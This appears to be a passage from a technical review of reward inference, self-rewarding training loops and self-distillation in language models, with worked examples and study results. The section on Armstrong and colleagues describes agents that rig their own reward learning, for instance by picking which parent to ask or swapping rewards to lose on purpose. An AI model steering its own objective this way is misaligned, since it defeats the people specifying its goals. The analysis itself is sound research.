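The correction adds a bonus for tokens that became more likely when the model was fine-tuned on good writing, and shrinks the bonus for tokens that are already very likely. The bonus uses the same ratio as an implicit reward. On a long-form writing benchmark, the fine-tuned model scored 83.1. Training on the endogenous reward raised the score to 84.5, and adding the correction raised it to 86.3. Using the bonus alone lowered it to 76.2. Language models judged the writing, so some of the gain could reflect their preferences.

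### Inferring a reward from sampled outputs

An engineer can also compare the outputs of a trained model with those of an earlier version and look for a reward that explains the difference. Joselowitz and colleagues did this in *Insights from the Inverse*, using Pythia language models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained the models with RLHF against a toxicity classifier and treated the trained models as experts. They paired non-toxic outputs from these experts with toxic outputs from the earlier versions and fitted a reward that scored the non-toxic ones higher by a margin.

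The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger one. But the researchers had chosen the pairs by toxicity in advance, so high accuracy shows that the method can learn a distinction it is given. It is weaker evidence that the method could discover an unknown objective.

Accuracy fell to 50 per cent when RLHF on the smaller model had gone badly and its outputs mixed toxic and non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to train new models. On a standard set of prompts, the smaller model's toxicity rate was 12.4 per cent before RLHF, 6.7 per cent after the original RLHF and 6.2 per cent after training on a good recovered reward. Training on a reward recovered from the badly trained model raised the rate to 16.5 per cent, worse than with no RLHF, because the method had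 treated a poor learner as an expert.

The larger model is a weaker test of reuse. The original RLHF lowered its toxicity rate only from 23.7 to 22.2 per cent, so the 22.3 per cent it reached with the recovered reward is close to both figures.

Several different rewards fitted the smaller model's behaviour about equally well. Some mostly penalised toxic text, while others mostly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because it could reflect the range of human preferences. But all the feedback in their experiment came from one classifier, so the variety arose from the ambiguity of the inference.

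In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou and colleagues try to measure and reduce this ambiguity. Their method returns a posterior, which assigns each possible reward a probability given the evidence. It assumes only that the trained model's output is usually better than the original model's for the same prompt, not that the trained model is a perfect expert. The method takes the evidence in five batches and uses the posterior from each as the starting point for the next.

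For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the log-determinant, a standard measure of the posterior's volume, fell from −196 after one round to −897 after five. The measure adds up contributions from every feature in the reward, so small reductions in uncertainty across many features can produce a large fall. If there is one feature for each of the 2,048 numbers in the model's internal representation, the typical uncertainty about a feature's weight fell by only about 16 per cent. The five-round posterior was no better than the one-round posterior at distinguishing the trained model's outputs from the original's (75.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 76.0), but it was somewhat better at identifying toxic texts one at a time.

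More evidence did help when Bou and colleagues used the rewards for training. Optimizing for the reward from the first batch produced fragments such as "Edit. And", while optimizing for rewards from later batches produced fluent text and reduced toxicity more.

To test whether the method could detect shortcuts, they also inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts. The spread of the posterior separated the affected outputs from normal ones with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An ordinary toxicity score reached at most 0.58. The method flags outputs that look unlike the training data, so it might miss a shortcut that was present throughout that data, which is the kind a trainer's blind spot would produce.

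Both groups knew the training signal in advance and counted a recovered reward as correct if it matched that signal. This tests whether the method recovers the training signal, but not whether the signal matches the intended objective. Suppose the toxicity classifier reacts to swear words but misses polite insults. After seeing five batches of outputs from a model trained with it, an auditor would be more confident in a reward that treats polite insults as harmless.

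## What happens when the recovered reward trains the same learner

Training a learner on the reward recovered from its own behaviour puts any flaw in that reward back into its policy. Whether the flaw stays the same size or grows depends mostly on which earlier policy the training penalty uses as its reference, and which one the developer compares the learner with when recovering the reward.

### One formula for the loop

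The loop follows from the relationship behind implicit rewards. With a penalty of weight β for departing from the reference policy, the best policy in RLHF is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where ∝ leaves out the rescaling factor. For a choice between answers A and B, training therefore adds (r(A) − r(B))/β to the log-odds of A. The implicit reward reverses this step by multiplying the change in log-odds by β.

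Suppose a learner began by choosing evenly between two equally good answers, A and B, and a quirk of its early training left it choosing A 60 per cent of the time. Its log-odds of choosing A have risen from 0 to ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so with β = 1 the recovered reward favours A by about 0.41.

If the developer goes back to the starting policy and trains on this reward with the same β, the log-odds rise from 0 to 0.41 and the learner again chooses A 60 per cent of the time. In general, substituting r = β log(π/π_ref) into the formula gives π_ref × π/π_ref, which is π. Chen and colleagues point out that this holds for DPO, where the best policy for a model's implicit reward is the model itself. The bias stays the same, which is the simplest form of lock-in.

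Good progress stalls in the same way. The earlier learner went from choosing A 20 per cent of the time to 40 per cent, on feedback that would eventually bring it to 65 per cent. Retraining it from the start on its own recovered reward brings it back only to 40 per cent, because that reward reflects only the progress it has already made.

This result depends on keeping β the same. Halving it for the retraining would double the shift and turn 60 per cent into 69. The result also depends on exact inference. An engineer who estimates the reward from 10,000 choices will typically get the log-odds wrong by about 0.02, and the next round will train the learner on that error as if it were part of the preference. Nothing corrects these errors, so they accumulate as a random walk. After 100 rounds they would typically come to about 0.2, enough to turn 60 per cent into 55 or 65.

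### Moving the reference policy

Developers often make the latest policy the new reference so that each round builds on the one before. If they keep the original recovered reward, every round adds another 0.41 to the log-odds of A. If they instead recompute the reward each round by comparing the latest policy with the original one, the total shift doubles each round, because the whole change so far becomes the next reward.

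| Reference for the penalty | Recovered reward | Share choosing A at first | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | Recomputed against the original policy | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Latest policy | Kept from the start | 60.0% | 69.2% | 77.1% | 83.5% |
| Latest policy | Recomputed against the original policy | 60.0% | 69.2% | 83.5% | 96.2% |

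None of these loops adds new evidence about A or B, yet in the last one a slight bias becomes a near-certainty in three rounds.

A moving reference can also help, because it extends whatever change training has made so far. For the learner that went from 20 to 40 per cent, one more round with the same recovered reward and a moved reference raises the share to 64 per cent, almost exactly the level the real feedback was leading to. But the developer cannot tell from the recovered reward that training should stop there, and another round raises the share to 83 per cent.

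Chen and colleagues run a loop of this kind on real models. In each round they compute the implicit reward from the two most recent versions of the model, then use the latest version as the reference for training. If every step were exact, each round would repeat the previous shift in log-odds, as in the middle row of the table. But the real procedure keeps only the best and worst answers, which discards the size of the reward gap, so the size of each shift depends partly on how long training lasts.

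Two rounds of training with a correction for length raised a Llama model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 18.2 to 25.1 and then 27.6 per cent. Zephyr's rose from 12.7 to 19.0 and then 20.7 per cent. Most of the gain came in the first round, and Chen and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds. GPT-4 Turbo also judged the answers, so some of the gain may reflect traits it happens to rate highly.

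Fresh outputs from the model were valuable in themselves. When Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr for two rounds on the original preference data alone, its win rate fell to about 5 per cent. The best mixture they tried for Zephyr took half its comparisons from the original data and half from the model's own outputs. They warn that a model trained only on its own outputs may keep reinforcing what it has already learned.

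How much outside evidence helps also depends on the reference. Suppose an outside signal alone would move the starting policy to 45 per cent A, and the developer trains on the average of this signal and the recovered reward. With the original policy as the reference, the learner goes from 60 per cent to 53, then 49, and eventually settles at 45. If the reference moves with the learner but the developer still recomputes the reward against the original policy, the share rises to 62, 66 and 71 per cent, even though half of each round's reward comes from a signal opposing the bias. In that loop, an equally weighted outside signal can overcome the bias only if it is stronger than the bias from the start.

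If the reward came from the last two policies, as in Chen and colleagues' method, the share would peak at 62 per cent and then fall. It would keep falling below 45 per cent, because even a constant outside signal accumulates from round to round when the reference moves.

### Using the model's own probability as the reward

Some methods, like the endogenous reward, skip the comparison with an earlier policy and reward each response by its log-probability under the current model. If the current model is also the reference, the formula becomes

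π_new(y) ∝ π(y) × exp(log π(y)/β) = π(y)^(1 + 1/β)

With β at 1, each round squares every probability and rescales the results. This is why the half-trained assistant became more long-winded with each round.

Suppose a model has three possible responses to a question, and the most likely one is wrong:

| Response | At first | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
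| Wrong | 40.0% | 46.4% | 57.5% | 73.2% |
| Right | 35.0% | 35.5% | 33.7% | 25.1% |
| Also wrong | 25.0% | 18.1% | 8.8% | 1.7% |

The ranking never changes, because raising numbers to the same power keeps them in the same order. The right response gains slightly at first, because it takes probability from the third response faster than it loses it to the top-ranked one. A developer who measured accuracy after one round would see a small improvement and might reasonably continue.

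The same procedure can greatly improve a model's average accuracy. In a set of 100 questions with these starting probabilities, the 40 per cent response might be right on 70 and the 35 per cent response on the other 30. Average accuracy would then start at 38.5 per cent, reach 59 per cent after three rounds and approach 70 per cent. Meanwhile, accuracy on the 30 questions would fall from 35 per cent towards zero, and the average score alone would not show that the model had locked in these errors.

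Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this kind of process sharpening. They accept that sharpening cannot create information the model lacks, but argue that it can make hidden knowledge easier to use. A model can easily calculate the probability of a given response, but finding its most probable response can be computationally hard. Training on the model's own probabilities does some of that search in advance.

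They also identify the tacit assumption that the most probable response is useful. To test it, they sampled 50 responses to each question and kept the most probable. Across seven models and six tasks, this often did better than greedy decoding, which builds a response by taking the most likely token at each step. For one small model, correct solutions to maths problems were noticeably more probable than incorrect ones. These results support the assumption on average, but it can still fail on individual questions.

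Sharpening preserves the ranking of complete responses but can change the ranking of the answers they contain. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time, spread over 12 wordings with a probability of 5 per cent each, and the wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, spread over four wordings with a probability of 10 per cent each. Because each wrong wording is more likely than each right one, squaring the probabilities lowers the share of right answers to 43 per cent after one round and 16 per cent after two.

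Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens, as some methods do, can even change the ranking of responses. For example, a 10-token response with an average log-probability of −0.5 per token is at first about 20 times as likely as a 40-token response with an average of −0.2. After one round of training with β at 0.05, the longer response is about 20 times as likely as the shorter one.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested this length-averaged reward on 25 maths problems. They trained a small Qwen model on each problem separately, for 100 passes, and checked whether its greedy answer changed. Training corrected two wrong answers and made one right answer wrong. On the other 22 problems, the model only became more confident in its initial preference, whether right or wrong. In both corrected cases, the sample with the highest reward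 was usually right during training, so the model's own probabilities already pointed to the right answer.

The formula treats every question separately, but a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. He and colleagues also trained the model on six problems, one at a time, where the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong. Its greedy answers to two problems outside this set went from wrong to right. Sharpening on one question can therefore improve the answer to another, even if it reinforces a mistake on the first. He and colleagues prove that rewarding the majority answer drives the probability of the model's initial majority answer to one, assuming that this majority stays the same and every update makes progress.

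### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, seem to reach a more hopeful conclusion. They study repeated training with log-probability as the reward and prove that dependence on the initial model decays exponentially with the number of rounds. They say this explains how self-rewarding models overcome a poor start.

The theorem needs four conditions:

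- The class of models contains the exact best policy for the training objective.
- The penalty weight β is at most of the order of 1/√n, where *n* is the number of comparisons in each round.
- The model's most likely response always leads the runner-up by a margin. The smallest gap in log-probability, over all prompts and rounds, is γ, which must be above zero.
- The probability of the most likely response never falls below some positive number *c*, for any prompt in any round.

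The result limits the share of prompts on which the model still lacks confidence after *T* rounds. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithms,

P[π_T(y*_T | x) ≤ 1 − δ] ≲ (1/(γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here δ sets the confidence threshold. With δ at 0.1, for example, the left-hand side is the share of prompts on which the model gives y*_T a probability of 90 per cent or less. κ₀ measures the initial model's uncertainty. It is the average, over prompts, of 1 divided by the probability of the most likely response, so κ₀ is 2.5 if that probability is 40 per cent on every prompt. The term containing κ₀ shrinks exponentially as *T* increases.

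Fu and colleagues call y*_T the optimal response, but they define it as the response to which the model itself gives the highest probability. The theorem therefore guarantees that the model will become confident in its own most probable response. No correct answer, rater or intended objective appears in the theorem.

This implies little about correctness. The model with the three responses meets the conditions on γ and *c*, since its margin is ln(40/35), or 0.13, and the probability of its most likely response never falls below 40 per cent. Yet it ends up putting all its probability on a wrong answer. Meeting the condition on β only makes this happen faster. With 10,000 comparisons per round, β could be about 0.01, and an exact update would raise every probability to the power of 101. After a single round, the wrong response would be about 700,000 times as likely as the right one.

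The effect of the model's initial lack of confidence fades over the rounds, but its initial preferences remain and, with exact updates, completely determine which response wins. The effect of low confidence does not fully disappear from the bound. Because *c* covers the initial model too, κ₀ cannot exceed 1/*c*, so the term that decays is never larger than the term that stays. For given values of γ and *c*, extra rounds can reduce the bound by at most half.

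The remaining term can be very large for long responses. If a model's top choice has a probability of at most 0.9 at each of 100 tokens, its most likely response has a probability of at most about 1 in 38,000. With a margin of 0.13 and δ at 0.1, it would take more than 200 million comparisons per round for the bound to fall below 1 and become informative. This estimate ignores the missing constants and logarithms, and real models may do much better than a worst-case bound.

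Fu and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the failure rate after a single round, where failure means that the new model gives its most likely response a probability of at most one half. For some difficult problems, no algorithm of this type can reduce the failure rate below roughly the square root of κ₀/n, multiplied by a factor for the size of the model class. A model with very low confidence may therefore need several rounds or a lot of data before it concentrates its probability on one response.

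They acknowledge that the early rounds do not aim to fit an external preference and that the model first becomes consistent with itself. But they also describe the result as a safeguard against a flawed initial model amplifying its own biases. The theorem does not support that claim, because this training amplifies a bias in favour of the most likely response. Log-probability is only one kind of self-reward. A model that grades its answers in words could rank a less likely response above a more likely one, and the formula above would not describe its training.

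### Learners that can steer the inference

In all these loops, the learner only follows its current reward, and any growth in its biases is a side effect. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) consider an agent that plans ahead using the rule by which its history of actions and observations determines its reward function. It acts to score well on whichever function it ends up with.

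Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal and brings a reward of 10, while medicine brings 1. If the parents always agree, asking either one reveals a fact the child cannot change. If the child knows the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

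Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that separate these cases. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on the environment, and the agent's history merely provides evidence about which environment it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Here *R* is a reward function, *h* is the agent's complete history, and the sum covers every possible environment μ. A process is unriggable if the agent's policy cannot change the expected reward function, which is the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their probabilities. Otherwise the process is riggable.

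The child's learning process is uninfluenceable if the parents always agree, and riggable if they are certain to disagree in a known way. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, each parent has an even chance of saying "banker", so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because the child's choice of whom to ask determines the answer whenever the parents would disagree.

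Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, on a large enough set of environments, that predicts the same observations and gives the same average reward function after every history. The two processes therefore lead to the same optimal behaviour.

Let B be the banker's reward function and D the doctor's. In the case with four equally likely combinations, the correct reward in the equivalent process is 1.5B − 0.5D if both parents would say "banker", 1.5D − 0.5B if both would say "doctor", and 0.5B + 0.5D if they would disagree. Once the mother has said "banker", the father is equally likely to say either, so the expected reward is the average of 1.5B − 0.5D and 0.5B + 0.5D, which is B, as in the original process.

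An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The two reward functions are still equally likely, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

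A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that scores worse than an alternative under every reward function it might learn. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either reward function, and that she will say "banker" while the father will say "doctor". Asking her gives the child 10 − 1 = 9 under the banker's reward function, and asking him gives 1 under the doctor's, so the child asks her. Yet asking the father would have scored one point more under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can produce this kind of loss if its reward functions are suitably relabelled.

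An agent may also avoid learning its objective. In a small grid world, both parents would say "doctor" if asked, and the agent knows this. Until it asks one of them, though, it gives each career half the weight, so it goes straight for the banker's money and scores 4.9 points under that weighting. Under the doctor reward, which either parent would have confirmed, it scores −0.1.

In a closed loop, the recovered reward is riggable, meaning that the learner's behaviour can steer it. If the learner chooses one of two options 60 per cent of the time, the engineer infers a reward that favours that option. A learner that could plan across rounds would therefore do best to show a preference for whatever is easiest to score well on. Armstrong and colleagues do not show that ordinary training produces such a planner, but biases can grow in these loops without one.

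Their remedy is to define the correct reward counterfactually, as the one the process would have learned if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. They compare this to telling an agent to maximise the reward someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but doing so gives it no information about what the envelope would otherwise have contained. Defining the reward this way makes any reward-learning process uninfluenceable.

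In the grid world, the default policy was to go to the mother, which made her answer correct by definition. The counterfactual agent then avoided the failures of the standard one:

| What the agent expects | True score of the standard agent | True score of the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 2.45 | 5.0 |

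In the first row, the standard agent loses 0.4 points by walking to the mother for an answer it already knows. In the last row, it asks the father because he is closer, and it pursues the wrong career whenever the parents disagree.

The remedy requires the agent to estimate what would have happened under a policy it did not follow. The designers must choose that policy well, because any mistake in it becomes part of the definition of success. They must also define precisely what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to settle a great deal in advance and give up some of their ability to correct the process later.

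A developer could apply the same idea to the closed loop by always inferring the reward from a frozen early copy of the learner, so later versions could not affect the reward by changing their behaviour. But if the frozen copy chose A 60 per cent of the time because of a quirk in its training, a preference for A would become part of the correct reward by definition, and nothing the learner did afterwards would count as evidence against it.

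## Self-distillation and the model as its own teacher

In the original version of self-distillation, a learner (the student) trains to match a copy of itself (the teacher). The student is often more accurate than the teacher, even though the teacher has no extra information.

### Why retraining on a model's own predictions can help

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, explain this puzzle for regression, which means fitting a function to numerical labels. The learner fits the labels subject to a penalty on complicated functions. Its predictions then replace the labels, and a new copy fits those. Mathematically, the labels are a sum of independent patterns, or directions. Each has a strength *d*, which reflects how easily the model can produce that pattern. With a penalty of weight *c*, one round of fitting keeps this share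 of a direction:

d / (c + d)

If the penalty is fixed at 1, a direction of strength 9 keeps 0.9 of its size in each round, and a direction of strength 1 keeps 0.5. After five rounds, the first has 0.59 of its original size and the second has 0.03. In the original analysis, the penalty changes from round to round because every round has to reach the same training error, but the weak directions still shrink fastest.

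This helps at first because random noise spreads over all directions, while the true pattern usually lies mainly in the strong ones. Suppose one direction has strength 9 and a true value of 3, ten directions have strength 1 and a true value of 0, and each has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The labels then have an expected squared error of 11. Ordinary training, which counts as the first round, reduces it to 3.4, and two rounds of self-distillation reduce it to 1.35. By then little noise is left to remove, so further rounds mainly shrink the true pattern, and the error rises to 1.9 after five rounds in total and 3.9 after ten. Mobahi and colleagues prove that the process cannot continue indefinitely, because the fitted function eventually collapses to zero.

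A student can improve most on its teacher when some labels are wrong. In *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, Das and Sanghavi (2023) train the student on a mixture of the teacher's predictions and the original labels. Giving the teacher more weight makes the student less sensitive to noise but increases its bias, the error that would remain on average over many noisy datasets. For example, in a direction whose strength equals the regularization penalty, imitating only the teacher cuts the variance to a quarter and multiplies the squared bias by 2.25. The student therefore outperforms the teacher when noise is the larger problem. In their classification experiments, imitating only the teacher brought no gain with clean labels, but the gain grew with the share of corrupted labels. With 30 or 50 per cent of labels corrupted, it even helped to give the teacher a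 weight above 1 and the labels a negative weight.

The regression proof assumes that the noise averages zero and is independent of the inputs. Occasional wrong button presses by a rater roughly fit this assumption. If raters all give long answers an extra point, the assumption fails, because the extra point is part of the pattern that links answers to scores. The student cannot distinguish it from a real preference, and if length is a strong direction, self-distillation preserves the bias as well as it preserves real preferences. Self-distillation can therefore correct random early errors but not systematic ones.

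### A copy that has seen the solution

On-policy self-distillation, the version that became popular for language models in 2026, gives the solution to one copy of the model, the teacher, as in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*. The other copy, the student, writes an attempt without the solution. The teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token at each position in the student's attempt, without writing any text itself. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

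Matching the teacher in this way is a form of reinforcement learning. Let π(a) be the probability that the student gives to token *a* at some position, and π_T(a) the probability that the teacher gives to it. A common measure of the gap between them is the reverse KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_T) = Σ π(a) × [log π(a) − log π_T(a)] = −[Σ π(a) log π_T(a) + H(π)]

Here H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a) is the entropy, which is higher when the student spreads its probability over more tokens. Minimizing the gap is the same as maximizing the bracket on the right. Its first term is the student's average reward if each token earns log π_T(a), and its second is a bonus for randomness. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) derive this result for a separate teacher in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, and the algebra is the same when the teacher is a copy of the learner. The derivation treats the text so far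 as fixed, so a token's reward doesn't include its effect on later tokens.

Training makes each token in the attempt more or less likely according to log π_T(a) − log π(a). Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information*, point out that when both copies share the same weights, this difference is how much the solution changes the model's log-probability for the token. A token that the solution raises from 20 to 60 per cent scores ln 3, or 1.10, and one that it lowers from 30 to 3 per cent scores −2.30. The score is calculated in the same way as an implicit reward, with the informed copy in place of the trained model and the uninformed copy in place of the reference policy.

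The main experiments in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* use the forward KL divergence, which weights the gap by the teacher's probabilities instead of the student's. The exact reward formula does not apply here, but Shen and colleagues show that every divergence in this family favours tokens that the solution makes more likely.

The solution is outside information, and it may contain a step that the learner would never have found. But the learner itself evaluates each token against that solution. If it misinterprets the solution, it will reward the wrong steps. The basic method also never checks whether the student's attempt reached the right answer. A related method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), gives the teacher copy of the model either an error message from running the student's code or one of the learner's own attempts that passed a check. In the second case, the only outside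 information is which attempts passed, as in expert iteration.

### Gains in accuracy and losses in deliberation

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* reports gains on three sets of competition maths problems. After 100 training steps of self-distillation, average accuracy rose from 37.1 to 42.5 per cent for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 61.2 to 61.4 for one with 4 billion and from 61.8 to 63.4 for one with 8 billion. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that rewards correct final answers, reached at best 37.7, 62.7 and 64.0 per cent for the same three models. GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens per problem, while self-distillation used one of 1,024.

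The two larger models overtook GRPO only when the comparison used their best checkpoint on each test. In their critical review *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (August 2026) warn that picking checkpoints this way inflates scores, especially on tests of only 30 questions. They also cite a measurement in which a self-distillation step took almost twice as long as a GRPO step, despite producing fewer tokens.

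Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, later found losses on the same tests. They trained five "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, and all five became less accurate. Accuracy fell least for OLMo-7B-Think, from 61.2 to 60.4 per cent, and most for Qwen3-1.7B, from 37.2 to 30.8 per cent. Models that do not reason at length improved slightly on a number puzzle.

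A difference in set-up probably explains much of the disagreement. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, the student wrote its practice attempts with thinking mode off. When Kaur and colleagues did the same with Qwen3-4B, its accuracy fell only from 59.1 to 59.0 per cent. With thinking mode on, it fell to 53.2 per cent.

The self-teacher has already seen the solution, so it does not need to reconsider its approach. Shen and colleagues find that it penalises words such as "Wait" and "Maybe", which signal reconsideration, and rewards words that follow easily once the answer is known. The reward therefore discourages the behaviour that lets a learner catch its own mistakes.

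Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how much less uncertainty a model expresses when it is given the solution. On 100 hard problems, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote about 13,000 tokens per attempt, with 183 expressions of uncertainty, and solved 30 per cent. When given the full solution, it wrote about 1,900 tokens, with 9 such expressions, and solved 98 per cent.

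They then trained the model on 800 correct answers of each kind. Before this training, the model scored 55 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition. It scored 51 per cent after training on the answers it had written without help, and 20 per cent after training on those it had written with the solution in view. Every training answer was correct, so checking the answers would not have prevented the drop.

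The second set of answers was also much shorter, so it is hard to say how much the missing uncertainty mattered. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues penalised uncertainty words during GRPO training, and accuracy fell, though less than under self-distillation. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), largely by the same group, reports training models on their own reasoning with expressions of uncertainty suppressed, after which the DeepSeek model's AIME score dropped from 50 to 30 per cent. Both results suggest that hesitation improves accuracy, although the penalty also shortened answers.

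The loss appears mainly when the model is allowed a long response. Kaur and colleagues found that their trained models matched or beat their earlier performance with a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but matched or fell below it with a limit of 32,000 or more. The teacher copy also wrote short answers, but it didn't need longer ones because it had the solution. The student learned to write short answers more reliably than it learned to solve the problems.

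Hesitation matters less when the training tasks resemble the test. Kim and colleagues note that SDPO beats GRPO on a chemistry dataset with only six types of problem. On varied maths problems, SDPO cut the DeepSeek model's score on the 2024 AIME by about 40 per cent.

In most of these experiments, Kim and colleagues kept the teacher fixed at the student's starting policy. When they instead moved the teacher's weights 5 per cent of the way towards the student's at each step, answers shortened faster and accuracy fell further. They interpret this as a feedback loop in which a more confident student produces a more confident teacher. A moving reference policy can amplify a bias in a similar way, but one comparison on one model is limited evidence of how common the effect is.

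### How common solutions crowd out rare ones

A self-teacher can also narrow the range of correct solutions. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, study a teacher copy that sees a randomly chosen correct solution, often one of the learner's own. They derive the policy that best matches such a teacher on average, with a penalty of weight β for departing from the original policy π₀:

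π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(E[log(π₀(y|demonstration) / π₀(y))] / (1 + β))

This has the same form as the best policy in RLHF, but the reward is how much the demonstrations raise the probability of answer *y*. Two correct answers can therefore have different rewards.

For example, a learner might use method A in two thirds of its correct solutions and method B in the rest, and never make a mistake. Suppose that seeing a demonstration of either method multiplies the odds of using that method by 4. Because the demonstrations come from the learner, the teacher sees A twice as often as B. With no penalty, the student that best matches this teacher uses A 76 per cent of the time. If that student becomes the next teacher, the share rises to 87 per cent and then to 95. A reward for correctness alone would leave the best policy at two to one, since both methods receive the same reward.

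On science questions, Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared self-distillation with GRPO by counting how often a model was right on a single attempt and how often at least one of 16 attempts was right:

| Model and training | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
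| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

Self-distillation gives better single answers, but extra attempts add much less. Robert and Qader describe the Qwen result as a fall in diversity, but the figures compare two training methods, so they show only that self-distillation left less variety than GRPO did.

The narrowing can cause a learner to fail when the method it uses most stops working. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to find paths through graphs with both short and long routes. The self-distilled model did well on similar graphs and on larger ones. It failed on graphs where they had removed a link on the routes to one of the two targets, because it had come to rely on the easy routes. Giving the teacher more diverse demonstrations from other models did not fix this.

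The proof assumes a teacher frozen at the original policy, but the teachers in these experiments changed along with the student. In the example above, a frozen teacher with a fixed set of demonstrations would stop at 76 per cent.

### Attempts to repair the self-teacher

Some fixes change what the teacher sees. Kaur and colleagues found that showing it only the final answer did less damage than showing it the full solution, but also brought smaller gains when answers had to be short. Robert and Qader report that accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher than with the full solution when the teacher instead saw a critique that repeated the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. A critic model wrote the critique, so some of the improvement may reflect that model's judgement.

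In their review, Robert and Qader propose that extra information helps only if the student could work it out at test time, and they rank the final answer alone as the riskiest kind. That ranking fits poorly with the finding that the full solution did more harm to thinking models. They acknowledge that the evidence only partly supports their ranking and that no study has compared all the kinds of information under the same conditions.

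Other fixes limit how far the student follows the teacher. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* caps the influence of any one vocabulary item, because stylistic words otherwise dominate the training signal. The cap kept accuracy from collapsing in the smallest model. One method that Robert and Qader describe shows the teacher the first half of a solution, then adds only 60 per cent of the further change that the complete solution would cause. It reduced the student's use of shortcuts by more than 20 per cent. Another varies how much of the solution the teacher sees during training, and gained between 1 and 2.3 percentage points.

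The most radical fix, from Shen and colleagues, reverses the signal by rewarding the student for moving away from the informed copy, which makes words like "Wait" more likely. They add this to GRPO's reward for correct answers, cap the bonus for such words, and switch the term off when the teacher becomes too certain for its scores to be informative. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy on five maths tests was 47.6 per cent before training. Ordinary self-distillation gave 45.9 per cent at best, GRPO gave 51.3 and the reversed version gave 62.8. Across five models, the reversed version beat GRPO by 2.1 to 11.5 points.

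Reversing the sign works here because the correctness check supplies the goal and the extra term mainly encourages deliberation. Without that check, it would be strange to reward a model for disagreeing with a teacher that has the solution. The ordinary signal helps in chemistry and in code that produces error messages, so the sign should not always be reversed. A developer needs outside evidence to decide which sign suits a task.

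### When a separate model is the teacher

Training with a different, usually stronger, teacher gives the learner knowledge it lacks. Experiments with such teachers also help to show where the self-teacher's problems come from. When Kaur and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to teach Qwen3-1.7B without a solution, the student's accuracy rose from 37.2 to 39.2 per cent. When they gave the same teacher the solution, the student's accuracy fell to 35.0 per cent. Giving the teacher extra information can therefore do harm even when the teacher is not a copy of the student.

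A separate teacher does not necessarily teach the student to solve new problems. Cui and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model using JustRL-1.5B, a version of the same model already trained with reinforcement learning, as the teacher. The student's accuracy on three years of AIME problems rose from 20.9 to 37.1 per cent. But after up to 1,024 attempts per problem and a manual check, they found no problem that the student could solve only after training. The original student had solved 73 problems at least once, and the trained one solved 65 of those. More attempts might still reveal an exception, but here training mostly made the student more likely to produce correct answers it could already produce.

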